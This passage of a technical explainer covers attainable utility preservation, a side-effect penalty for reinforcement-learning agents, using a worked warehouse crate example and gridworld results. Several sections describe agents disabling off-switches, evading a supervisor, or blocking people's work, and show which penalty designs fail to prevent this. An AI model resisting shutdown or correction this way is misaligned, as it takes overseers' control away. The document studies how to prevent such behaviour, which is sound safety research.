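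All of this depends on using attainable utilities as coordinates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings and work with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. Its single-step penalty is the mean absolute change in expected auxiliary utility between the beliefs before and after the action. These utilities score the state itself, not what the agent could attain from it. If the three utilities only recorded whether the crate was at M, L or C, a slide and a shove would each change two of them by 1, and both would get a penalty of 2/3. To penalize the two actions differently, the designers would need a utility that itself records whether the crate can still be moved. Nayebi suggests a utility of this kind for the off switch, equal to 1 while the switch works and 0 once it doesn't.

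### A lower bound from power

The reversibility bound says when the penalty must be small. Another result in the thesis says when it can't be. Turner starts from the average optimal value of a state, which is its attainable utility averaged over a distribution of reward functions, as a measure of how well the agent could pursue a range of goals from there. The thesis's formal measure of *power* adjusts this average in two ways:

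$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

It subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control, and rescales the rest to keep it bounded as γ approaches 1. For the crate, let the three auxiliary rewards be equally likely.

| Crate's position | Average optimal value | Power |
|---|---|---|
| On its mark (M) | 9.33 | 1 |
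| In the bay (L) | 9.03 | 0.97 |
| In the corner (C) | 3.33 | 0.33 |

A power of 1 is the maximum here. From M, the robot can put the crate in any of the three positions in one step and keep it there.

The attainable utility distance between two outcomes is at least the absolute difference between their average optimal values, because an average of absolute values can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average. For the same reason, the penalty for a finite auxiliary set is at least the absolute value of the net change in the Q-values.

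| Action | Net change in Q-values | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the crate left | −0.81 | 2.61 |
| Shove it into the corner | −16.2 | 18 |
| Roll away from the supervisor at the last moment | +25.2 | 25.2 |

The gap between the two columns is always twice the smaller of the total gains and the total losses. Rolling away causes no losses, so the gap is zero and the penalty equals the total gain in ability. The penalty is therefore always at least as large as the average gain or loss in ability over the auxiliary set.

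The bound doesn't hold in reverse, since the penalty can be large even when average ability stays the same. For example, a conveyor is about to carry the crate into a left-hand corner, and a robot diverts it into a right-hand one. With one auxiliary reward for each corner, the values change from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The average is 5 in both cases, but the penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18. AUP therefore penalizes exchanging one set of abilities for another, as well as gaining or losing abilities overall.

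A penalty on the net change would reward the agent for gaining attainable utility. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive such a penalty from a game in which a human reveals the true reward at a random time. If the human reveals it with a fixed probability *p* at each step, the agent solves the game by maximizing the average reward minus *p*/(1 − *p*) times its average loss of attainable utility, compared with a fixed policy such as doing nothing from the start. A gain counts as a negative loss, so rolling away from the supervisor would earn a bonus where AUP subtracts a penalty. This problem doesn't arise in the game, because the agent is assumed to be unable to affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it in order to keep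 its power.

### Convergence of Q-learning

The bounds concern exact Q-values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Turner and colleagues show that the estimates for *R*_AUP converge to the exact Q-values with probability 1, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and auxiliary rewards, and γ is less than 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state without end, while its other choices become greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimate.
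- The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- SCALE is always positive and converges too.

Ordinary Q-learning converges for each auxiliary reward, since those rewards never change. The penalty for one action involves 2*n* Q-values, so once each is within ε/(2*n*) of its exact value, the penalty is within ε of its own. The penalty divided by SCALE also converges, because SCALE is bounded away from zero. So for any δ > 0, *R*_AUP eventually stays within δ of its final value. An error of δ at every step changes a discounted total by at most δ/(1 − γ), so in the crate example a lasting error of 0.01 in the reward changes the Q-values by at most 0.1. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the Q-values for *R*_AUP converge to their exact values.

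The first stage relies on a convergence proof that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published in 1992. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains the first version of that result to be verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Turner and colleagues give proof outlines for the later stages, which are specific to AUP.

Their experiments do not meet the third condition, because they kept the learning rate at 1, and the squares of a constant rate add up to infinity. This does no harm in their grids, where an action always has the same result in the same state, so there is no noise for a shrinking learning rate to average out. The theorem also does not guarantee that the estimates converge in the 2020 experiments, which have random events in the environment and use neural networks instead of tables.

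## The comparison with doing nothing

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step from the current state, but designers could choose a different comparison. Krakovna and colleagues split a side-effect penalty into a *baseline*, the situation used for comparison, and a measure of how far the agent's situation is from that baseline. AUP measures this distance in attainable utilities. With a badly chosen baseline, the same measure can give an agent reasons to meddle or to undo its own work.

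### Three baselines

- The *starting state baseline* is the state the world was in when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen ∅ at every step.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would come next if the agent chose ∅ now, having acted as it did up to this point.

AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner notes that other baselines change only the term *Q*(*s*, ∅) in the penalty. For auxiliary rewards that depend only on the state, the baseline state replaces the state after ∅ in the distance formula.

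Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about what makes the world suitable for the correct reward function. For the starting state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already suitable when the agent arrived. For the inaction baseline, it is that the processes running at that moment would have made the world suitable. For the stepwise baseline, it is that such processes, including other people's actions, keep responding to what the agent does.

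The starting state baseline can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. For example, the hands of a clock move whether or not the agent acts, and the agent incurs a penalty for this movement if it affects any auxiliary reward. An agent that could stop the clock would then have a reason to do so. Both inaction baselines avoid this problem because the hands also move in a world where the agent does nothing.

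Stopping a clock is harmless, but the same incentive can lead an agent to interfere with other people's work. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, a pallet is on its way to a worker, and the agent can block it. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with a starting state baseline and a penalty on attainable utility blocked the pallet and took the sushi off the belt, even though neither act brought them closer to their goal.

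The crate example shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose that at the first step a worker is about to carry the crate away for good, but will leave without it if the robot slides it into the bay first. The three attainable utilities start at 9.1, 9 and 9, because the robot still has time to move the crate, and all fall to 0 once the crate is gone. Ignoring the primary reward, the penalties are as follows.

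| Baseline | Robot lets the worker take the crate | Robot slides the crate away first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 24.39 at every step | 1.8 at every step |
| Inaction | 0 | 24.39 at every step |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 24.39 once |

With the starting state baseline, the robot does much better by snatching the crate from the worker. The other two baselines penalize interference heavily. They differ in how long the robot keeps incurring the penalty, and this difference causes a problem for the inaction baseline.

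Turner and colleagues illustrate that trouble with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It takes a vase off a conveyor belt and collects its reward. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the inaction baseline contains a broken vase from then on. The robot incurs a penalty at every step while the real vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *offsetting*.

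Offsetting can also happen in a world where nothing moves by itself. In the ordinary crate example, the crate would still be on its mark if the robot had never acted, so sliding it into the bay incurs a penalty of 2.61 at every step until it is back. With λ = 1 and SCALE fixed at 26.2, that is about 0.1 per step. If the crate is never returned, the discounted total is 1.0, which is more than the reward of 0.8 for clearing the aisle. But if the robot slides the crate away, collects the 0.8 and pulls the crate back on the next step, it incurs the penalty only once and keeps 0.70, even though the aisle is blocked again.

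### No refund

With the stepwise baseline, the robot gets a penalty of 2.61 for sliding the crate into the bay and another 2.61 for pulling it back, a total of 5.22, although the crate ends where it began. After scaling and discounting, the round trip is worth about 0.61 to the robot, compared with 0.70 for leaving the crate in the bay, so the robot has no reason to undo its task.

The stepwise baseline removes offsetting by counting every change once, when the agent causes it. But it doesn't distinguish harmful offsetting from tidying up. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it before leaving. Closing the door incurs its own penalty, so the robot leaves it open unless the primary reward makes closing it worthwhile.

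Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. If the robot opens and closes a door within that period, the door adds nothing to the penalty. The agent can still offset harmfully within the period, but they consider this less worrying than reversing old changes. By the time an agent reverses an old change, people may have made decisions that depend on it.

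### Delayed effects

A one-step comparison works badly when an action's consequences take longer to arrive, as when the supervisor was two steps from the switch. If the best policy for an auxiliary reward could still take the action one step later, the two Q-values will be close, however important the action is.

Turner and colleagues' example is an off-switch. An agent will shut down unless it chooses the action *disable* within its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward, *R*ₒₙ, is 1 in every state except shutdown, where it is 0. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it stays on forever, so

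$$Q_{\text{on}}(s_1,\text{disable})=1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If it does nothing at the first step, it is still on at the second, and the best policy for *R*ₒₙ then disables the switch. The agent again collects 1 at every step:

$$Q_{\text{on}}(s_1,\varnothing)=1+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 0. Turner and colleagues instead give ∅ a value of γ/(1 − γ), which makes the penalty 1, and Turner repeats these figures in the thesis. The figures would be correct if the idle first step earned nothing, but by definition *R*ₒₙ is 1 in the first state whatever the agent does there. Either penalty is far too small, because a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor in their experiments.

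The penalty can also leave out damage to the crate if the damage is delayed. Suppose the robot can put the crate on a short belt. If the robot does nothing on the next step, the belt drops the crate into the corner, but until then the robot can still pull it back onto its mark. With the crate on the belt, the attainable utilities are 9, 8.1 and 9, compared with 10, 9 and 9 on the mark. The penalty for using the belt is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, and the robot incurs no further penalty when it does nothing and the crate drops. The penalty for jamming the crate directly is 18, and even the harmless slide has a penalty of 2.61.

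The remedy is a *rollout*, a simulation of several steps. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for the remaining steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the auxiliary Q-values at the end. In the off-switch example, a two-step rollout is enough. The agent ends up on if it disables the switch and off if it does nothing, so disabling the switch gets the full penalty of 1/(1 − γ).

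The same method corrects both warehouse cases. To evaluate the belt, the robot compares the Q-values of a second idle step in the two simulations.

| First action | Penalty without a rollout | Penalty with a two-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the crate into the bay | 2.61 | 4.61 |
| Put it on the belt | 1.71 | 19 |
| Roll away from a supervisor two steps from the switch | 1.62 | 25.2 |

A rollout has to be long enough for the effect to appear. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that step. They instead average over the whole idle future, giving less weight to later states. If *s*ₖ is the state after *k* idle steps from *s*, the *rollout value* for the auxiliary reward *R*ᵢ is

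$$RV_i(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_i^*(s_k)$$

The penalty then compares the rollout values of the state after the action and the state after ∅. The differences, summed over the three auxiliary rewards, are 2.9 for the slide, 18.19 for the belt and 20 for the shove. If idle steps have predictable results, the recursion *RV*ᵢ(*s*) = (1 − γ)*V*ᵢ\*(*s*) + γ*RV*ᵢ(*s*₁) can replace the infinite sum. Krakovna and colleagues print a version that multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which is inconsistent with their own sum.

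Rollouts make the agent less likely to start delayed damage, but they don't help it stop the damage once it has begun. Once the crate is on the belt, it will jam in the corner if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise baseline now includes a jammed crate. The penalty for pulling the crate back is 18 without a rollout and 20 with one. The robot would be penalized about as much for correcting its own mistake as for jamming the crate directly. The inaction baseline handles this case well. The crate would still be on its mark if the robot had never acted, so pulling it back ends the penalty. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), discusses this conflict between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding harmful offsetting in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

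### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in experiments that they posted in 2019 and published in 2020. They used five small grids, each with one possible side effect:

- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner.
- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- *Correction*: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
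- *Offset*: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal. Offset had no goal to reach, so there the agent earned 1 for rescuing the vase. Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 from the agent's score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. In Correction, no agent could reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best it could do was leave the task unfinished.

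Most of the agents were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid and calculated the penalty by simulating idle steps up to the ninth. The other two were an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty and a *model-free* AUP agent, which learned from experience and used the one-step comparison. The planners with AUP penalties took their auxiliary Q-values from the model-free agent. Three variants each changed one part of the design, so that any new failure could be traced to that part. Turner and colleagues also included relative reachability, a penalty on losing access to states, with the inaction baseline.

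| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
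| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent with no penalty, shown in the bottom row, neither blocks the pallet nor puts the vase back, since it gains nothing from either action. Offset and Interference therefore differ from the other tests in that they can catch only a penalty that creates a bad incentive of its own. The inaction baseline led both agents that used it to return the vase to the belt in Offset, and the starting state baseline led the agent to block the pallet in Interference.

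Correction was the hardest test, with five failures. Model-free AUP failed because one idle step still left time to disable the switch. Turner and colleagues say the starting state baseline failed for the same reason, since an agent in its starting state can still prevent the shutdown. The decreases-only version and relative reachability failed because they don't penalize gains. Only planners that penalized gains and compared their actions with an idle rollout accepted shutdown. The rollout's length made little difference as long as it covered the relevant events.

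Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. In that case, AUP's advantage here would come from those two choices. In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure, using a Q-learning agent and a perfect model for simulating idle steps. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline and rollouts did well in all three grids where they could run it. Their results for attainable utility, counting both gains and losses, were as follows.

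| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on its way to a customer | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase on a belt | pass | fail | pass |
| Crate near a corner | pass | pass | pass |
| Off-switch | pass | pass | not tested |

The entry is missing because the method used to compute rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, so it could not be used in the off-switch grid.

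The two studies got different results for the starting state baseline in the off-switch test. With this baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but none of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that disabling the switch is irreversible, so it permanently takes the agent away from its starting state. The weight on the penalty may also explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.67 and found that their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights in each environment and kept the one that performed best.

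These grids had dozens of states and fixed layouts, and the agent that passed every test needed a perfect simulator. In 2020, Turner and colleagues returned to the one-step comparison for SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and change. Turner reports that in a task where new cells appear at random, the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state usually earned no reward in this task. The one-step comparison was useful well beyond the small grids, but SafeLife has no off-switch, so it can't test for the model-free agent's failure in Correction.

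### What counts as doing nothing

In a grid, doing nothing means staying in the same square. For a physical robot, the designers must decide what it means. Krakovna and colleagues define ∅ as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This can be a poor standard when the robot is in the middle of a task.

Suppose the floor slopes and the robot has to brace the crate to keep it on its mark. If ∅ switches off the motors, the crate rolls into the corner. The penalty is then 18 for every step the robot holds the crate steady, and 0 for shoving it into the corner, because it would have ended up there anyway. The robot therefore shoves the crate and keeps its full reward of 1. If ∅ instead locks the motors in position, the penalties are reversed, even though the warehouse and the auxiliary rewards are the same.

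Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it's hard to define such a default without referring to the task. Rollouts can make the problem worse, because a car may stay on the road for a tenth of a second without steering but not for several seconds, so a longer simulation is more likely to end in a crash whatever the agent does first.

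Naiff and Goel note that the difficulty extends to any task that is dangerous to interrupt. Crossing a forklift lane may be safe if the robot keeps moving, but a rollout in which it does nothing from the middle of the lane leaves it standing there when the forklift arrives. The robot may therefore incur a large penalty for a plan that would do no harm if completed. This caution is useful if someone may switch the robot off halfway across, but otherwise it only makes the robot avoid the lane.

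Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing. Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human or shut itself off, and adds a symbolic no-op for calculating the penalty. The assistant can never choose this no-op, which by definition leaves the world exactly as it is. This supplies a baseline in any environment, but it leaves out changes that would happen anyway. During a real idle step, a clock keeps running and a worker may carry off a crate. Because the symbolic no-op excludes such changes, the agent could be penalized for what other people do. This matters little in a game with a single round, where almost nothing else happens. In a warehouse, it would recreate the problem with the starting state baseline, except that the starting point would be updated at every step.

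Recent proposals for other kinds of agent replace the no-op with a more suitable reference action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance-style scheme for software agents that make payments, send emails or change databases. The scheme compares each intended action with a "safe default", the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. A contract fixes the default before anyone knows what the action will cost, so that the agent's operator can't pick whichever default makes the action look harmless.

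In medicine, withholding treatment has consequences of its own. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate at which an action harms people compared with a reference action, which the designers can either specify or take from an existing policy. For a patient with an early-stage illness, for example, surgery may do harm that a less invasive treatment would avoid. Another possible comparison is with letting a human decide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy in which an agent can hand any decision to a person, and its performance is compared with how well it would be expected to do if it always did so. This comparison is used to judge performance, whereas the baseline in AUP is used only to measure impact.

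The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an agent that walks through a grid of breakable vats, some with a person trapped inside. The penalty is the average loss in Q-value compared with doing nothing (∅), taken over a set of random auxiliary rewards, with gains ignored. In a grid with no one to rescue, the share of vats still whole at the end rose from 4% without the penalty to more than 99% with it.

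When a vat on the shortest route held a person, the agent without a penalty freed that person 99% of the time, because it smashed the vat to save steps. With the penalty, it freed the person 0.3% of the time. Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, even if someone is trapped, but breaking the vat is penalized. To get the agent to help, Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for improving the other person's situation, which brought the rescue rate back above 99%.

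## The choice of auxiliary rewards

The auxiliary set determines which abilities AUP measures when it compares an action with the alternative set by the baseline. AUP does not penalize damage that changes none of the auxiliary Q-values, yet its definition leaves the choice of these rewards almost entirely to the designers.

Turner and colleagues ask the designers for a finite set of reward functions, each of which gives a number for every state and action. The agent has to learn separate Q-values for each function, so the set can't be infinite, unlike the set of all computable utility functions in the 2018 version. If the designers use the sum of the no-op's Q-values as SCALE, that sum must also be positive in every state. Positive rewards guarantee this. A set with only the mark and bay rewards would not work, because both Q-values are 0 once the crate is in the corner, and the formula then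 divides by zero.

The auxiliary set doesn't have to include the correct reward function. Turner and colleagues report as a key finding that AUP tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward even when it isn't in the set. The auxiliary rewards also don't have to be compatible with one another or describe anything worth doing, since the agent never has to pursue them.

### What each member contributes

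Since the penalty is a sum, we can look at its terms one at a time. The table shows the term that each of three possible auxiliary rewards adds for three actions. The *survival reward* is *R*ₒₙ from the off-switch example, which is 1 for every step that the robot begins switched on.

| Auxiliary reward | Slide the crate into the bay | Shove it into the corner | Roll away from the supervisor at the last moment |
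|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward of 1, on or off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark reward | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Survival reward | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Under a constant reward, the robot collects the same total whatever it does, so no action changes the Q-value. The same goes for any reward that depends only on things the robot can't influence, such as the weather. But a constant reward still adds 10 to SCALE, so adding it to the original three rewards at λ = 1 lowers the scaled penalty for the shove from about 0.69 to 18/36.2, or about 0.50.

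A second copy of the mark reward doubles that reward's share of the penalty. The total rises from 2.61 to 3.51 for the slide and from 18 to 27 for the shove. Multiplying the mark reward by 2 would have the same effect, so a reward that runs from 0 to 100 will outweigh others that run from 0 to 1. Near-duplicates cause the same problem but are harder to notice. If designers write a separate reward for each of five kinds of part that workers take from the crate, they count the crate five times.

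With the survival reward, the penalty falls mainly on actions that affect whether the robot is shut down. The robot stays on whether it slides the crate or jams it, so neither action is penalized. Evading the supervisor gets a penalty of 9, and so does switching itself off when nobody has asked it to. Other actions are penalized only if they change how long the robot could stay on, for example by draining its battery. If this were the only auxiliary reward, it would protect the off-switch but not the crate.

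### A set that fails

Now let the corner reward be the only member. The penalties are then 0.81 for the slide and 0.9 for the shove, and SCALE is 8.1. To make the gentle option more attractive than before, suppose the slide earns a primary reward of 0.9 instead of 0.8, while the shove still earns 1. The robot's rewards are then

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{corner})=1-\frac{0.9\,\lambda}{8.1}=1-\frac{\lambda}{9}$$

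$$R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{left})=0.9-\frac{0.81\,\lambda}{8.1}=0.9\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{9}\right)$$

No λ makes the robot slide the crate, because the reward for sliding is always nine tenths of the reward for shoving. When λ is below 9, both rewards are positive, so the robot shoves the crate and jams it. When λ is above 9, both are negative, so the robot does nothing.

More generally, a λ that makes the robot slide exists only if the ratio of the two penalties is larger than the ratio of the two primary rewards. Here, both ratios are 1/0.9, so no such λ exists. With the mark reward as the only auxiliary reward, the penalties are 0.9 and 9, a ratio of 10, and any λ between about 0.12 and 10 works.

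The corner reward fails because it is the only goal that the shove doesn't damage. Its two penalties reflect only a step gained or lost on the way to the corner. The designers might not notice the problem, since both penalties are positive and raising λ does eventually stop the damage. As they raised λ, they would see the robot go directly from jamming the crate to doing no work.

### One reward per state

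To cover every state, designers could include an *indicator reward* for each one, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Krakovna and colleagues show that attainable utility then measures how easily the agent can reach each state, provided it can collect each reward only once. If the agent needs *N* steps to reach a state, its attainable utility for that state's reward is γ^*N*. The crate rewards are indicators for the crate's three positions, but the agent can collect them at every step, so the attainable utilities are 10, 9 and 8.1 instead of 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

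In Naiff and Goel's formulation, relative reachability uses all the indicators, weights each by one over the number of states, and counts only losses. In AUP, the designers choose the set of auxiliary rewards.

Indicators for every state also distinguish whether the robot has collected its primary reward, which the three crate rewards ignore. The crate can be on its mark with the reward uncollected, or in any of the three positions with the reward collected, so there are four reachable states and four indicators. Once the robot has finished its task, it can never return to the first of these states. The penalty for the slide rises from 2.61 to 11.52, and 9 of that comes from the robot completing its task. The penalty for the shove rises to 25.29, which is about twice the penalty for the slide instead of seven times.

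Calculating the reachability of every state from every other is also a problem, because the number of values to estimate is the square of the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this is impractical beyond small grids, and suggest using a smaller set of representative states. They also suggest giving more weight to the states people care about most, and learning these weights from human feedback. The weights would improve the penalty, but they would bring back some of the work of specifying what people want, which AUP was supposed to avoid.

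### Random rewards

Turner and colleagues gave every state in their grids an independent random number between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward, and drew new rewards for each trial. Choosing rewards at random requires no knowledge of the environment, and designers can't bias them toward the side effects they have in mind. The agents avoided the side effects even though no auxiliary reward described a crate, a person or a vase.

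Tong and colleagues used the same method in 2025 for their agent in the grid with breakable vats, again with 30 random rewards. They changed how the agent learns the auxiliary Q-values, so that a new estimate replaces the old one only when it is higher. This is safe in their grid because every action has a predictable result. If results were random, each estimate would stay at the value from the agent's luckiest outcome.

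Tong and colleagues also use these Q-values in the extra reward that gets their agent to rescue people. The reward uses the agent's own auxiliary Q-values to compare the trapped person's position with and without the agent's action. An agent that climbs into a vat stays there until the episode ends, so it learns from experience what being trapped is worth. Under most random rewards, being trapped is worth little, because a trapped agent collects the reward of a single state while a free one can move to a better state. The person's real goals are unknown, and Tong and colleagues argue that random rewards are suitable because using them doesn't require assuming that the person shares the agent's task.

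Independent random numbers work less well as the number of states grows. Suppose an agent can reach 50 states and stay in whichever has the highest reward. If an accident puts half of them out of reach, the best reward still available falls on average from 50/51 to 25/26, or by about 0.019, ignoring travel time. At γ = 0.996, attainable utility falls by about 4.7, well above the limit of 1 for a change that the agent can reverse in one step. With a million states, the same accident reduces attainable utility by only about 0.00025, because a remaining state almost always has nearly the same reward as the best one lost. Permanently losing half the states would then incur a far smaller penalty than an ordinary step in the wrong direction.

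### A learned encoding

Giving each state its own random reward was impractical in SafeLife. A neural network can handle billions of states by treating similar ones alike, but independent random rewards are unrelated even between similar states. Turner and colleagues expected that learning Q-values for such a reward function would take an extreme amount of experience.

They therefore built the reward from what the agent sees. They used the screens from its random exploration to train a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses each screen into a few numbers and the second reconstructs the screen from them. In the main version, the first network produced a single number, which was the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what this number should represent, and a higher number isn't better in any sense that matters to people. But similar screens tend to get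 similar numbers, so a network can learn how well the agent could raise the number from a given state.

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, a randomly weighted sum of the values in a shrunken copy of the screen. It cut side effects by 48% in the task where new cells appear at random, but had little effect in the others and none in one of them. The learned encoding did better overall, so even an arbitrary auxiliary reward seems to benefit from some structure.

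Turner and colleagues tried compressing the screen into as many as 64 numbers, drawing a random weight for each and using the weighted sum as the auxiliary reward. Using more numbers mostly increased side effects, apparently because the agent learned the Q-values for these rewards less well. With a single number, the agent earned less primary reward as it trained on more levels, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't describe so many levels. When every episode took place in a new level, an encoding with 16 numbers could still reduce side effects substantially without lowering the primary reward.

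### Rewards related to the task

Designers who know something about the agent's surroundings can use that knowledge to choose the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with the factory's equipment. The designers then give it a more ambitious task and use the Q-values from its earlier training in the penalty. The agent would be penalized for breaking a vase, making a mess or damaging the equipment, even though nobody listed these as side effects. This is because each Q-function reflects everything that affects how well the agent could achieve the corresponding goal, including accidents the designers would never have thought of.

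Turner and colleagues suggest that a few rewards of this kind might be enough even when the agent can't observe its whole environment, but they did not test this. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so it would also penalize the agent for repairing the equipment.

In a 2025 paper on *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or shut them down, Nayebi requires only that the auxiliary utilities lie between 0 and 1, so that their average change does too. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, and the proofs depend on weights large enough for the more important terms to override the others, which is possible only if every term has a known limit. Besides the utility for a working off-switch, Nayebi suggests one for an intact power supply, but writes that the proofs need no specific choice and that a diverse set is enough.

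That freedom exists because the proofs assume little about this term. They show that the agent picks an action with the lowest penalty, whatever the penalty measures. If all the utilities were constant, every action would have a penalty of 0, and the guarantee would hold without protecting anything. However, Nayebi protects access to the off-switch with a separate term that has a larger weight, so that protection remains even if designers forget to include the switch among the auxiliary utilities.

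### The agent's own reward

Turner also proposed dropping the separate auxiliary rewards and measuring the agent's ability to pursue its primary reward instead. Turner intended this for agents far more capable than those in the grids, because such capable agents might find ways to gain power without changing any auxiliary Q-value.

Suppose the survival reward is the only auxiliary reward. A very capable agent could build a machine that monitors its behavior and, whenever the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, restricts the agent to its earlier abilities. The Q-values for survival would then stay the same however much power the agent gained for its real goal. Turner argues that agents seek power because it helps them achieve their own goals, so the penalty should measure their ability to achieve those goals. The agent could then no longer use the machine to avoid the penalty,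 because limiting this ability would also keep the agent from using its new power.

Turner made three further changes. The penalty leaves out the reward for the present step, so that the agent can collect reward without a penalty for collecting it. It counts only gains in ability. And it divides these gains by what the agent would lose if it idled for one step. With *V\** and *Q* now referring to the primary reward, the agent maximizes

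$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_a)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_\varnothing)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

If idling is already the best action, the denominator is 0 and the agent simply idles.

This version no longer protects the crate. Before the robot clears the aisle, it can attain a primary reward of 1, and afterwards 0, whichever way it moved the crate. Sliding and shoving therefore both reduce its attainable utility, so neither gets a penalty, and the robot shoves the crate into the corner. Bringing back the absolute value wouldn't help, because both actions would get the same penalty.

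Evading shutdown incurs a penalty. If the robot rolls away from the supervisor at the last moment, its attainable primary reward after that step is 1 instead of 0. It would have lost 0.9 by idling, so the penalty is λ/0.9. Turner reports that in the grid with the off-switch, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while the original model-free agent did so for any λ up to 1.

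Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, analyzed the formula and concluded that it doesn't really measure power. Shah assumes that actions have predictable results and that the primary reward depends only on the state. The current step's reward then cancels in the denominator, leaving γ times the difference between the value after the best action and the value after idling. If the agent takes the best action, the numerator is that same difference without the γ. The penalty is therefore λ/γ for every optimal step that beats idling, however much ability the step gains the agent. With discounting, the total penalty for always acting optimally is finite. Shah concluded that it would be infinite because he left discounting out of the sum.

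The division causes this problem, so Shah next replaces the denominator with a constant, which λ can absorb, and assumes that idling leaves the world exactly as it is. The argument then has four steps:

1. If the agent moves from state *s*ᵢ to state *s*ᵢ₊₁ and does at least as well as by idling, its penalty is λ times *V\*(s*ᵢ₊₁*)* − *V\*(s*ᵢ*)*.
2. Over a whole course of action, the value of each later state appears twice. The agent pays for it on arriving and gets it back on leaving, one step later.
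3. Because of the discounting, the refund is worth only γ times the payment. The agent loses the remaining share, 1 − γ, for every state it passes through.
4. The value of the starting state is the same for every course of action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The agent therefore behaves as if its reward in each later state were

$$R(s)-k\,V^*(s),\qquad k=\frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

Shah's version of *k* omits the division by γ, which doesn't affect the argument. The result is a penalty proportional to how good the agent's state is for the primary reward. Shah compares this to *satisficing*, which means settling for an outcome that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A robot that learns to fold boxes faster would get the same penalty as one that seizes a second folding machine from someone else, if both could then attain the same reward.

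Turner later expressed sympathy with such objections and thought there might be a better way to formalize doing a task without gaining power in order to do it. The 2020 paper and the thesis both define AUP with a separate auxiliary set.

### How many rewards are enough

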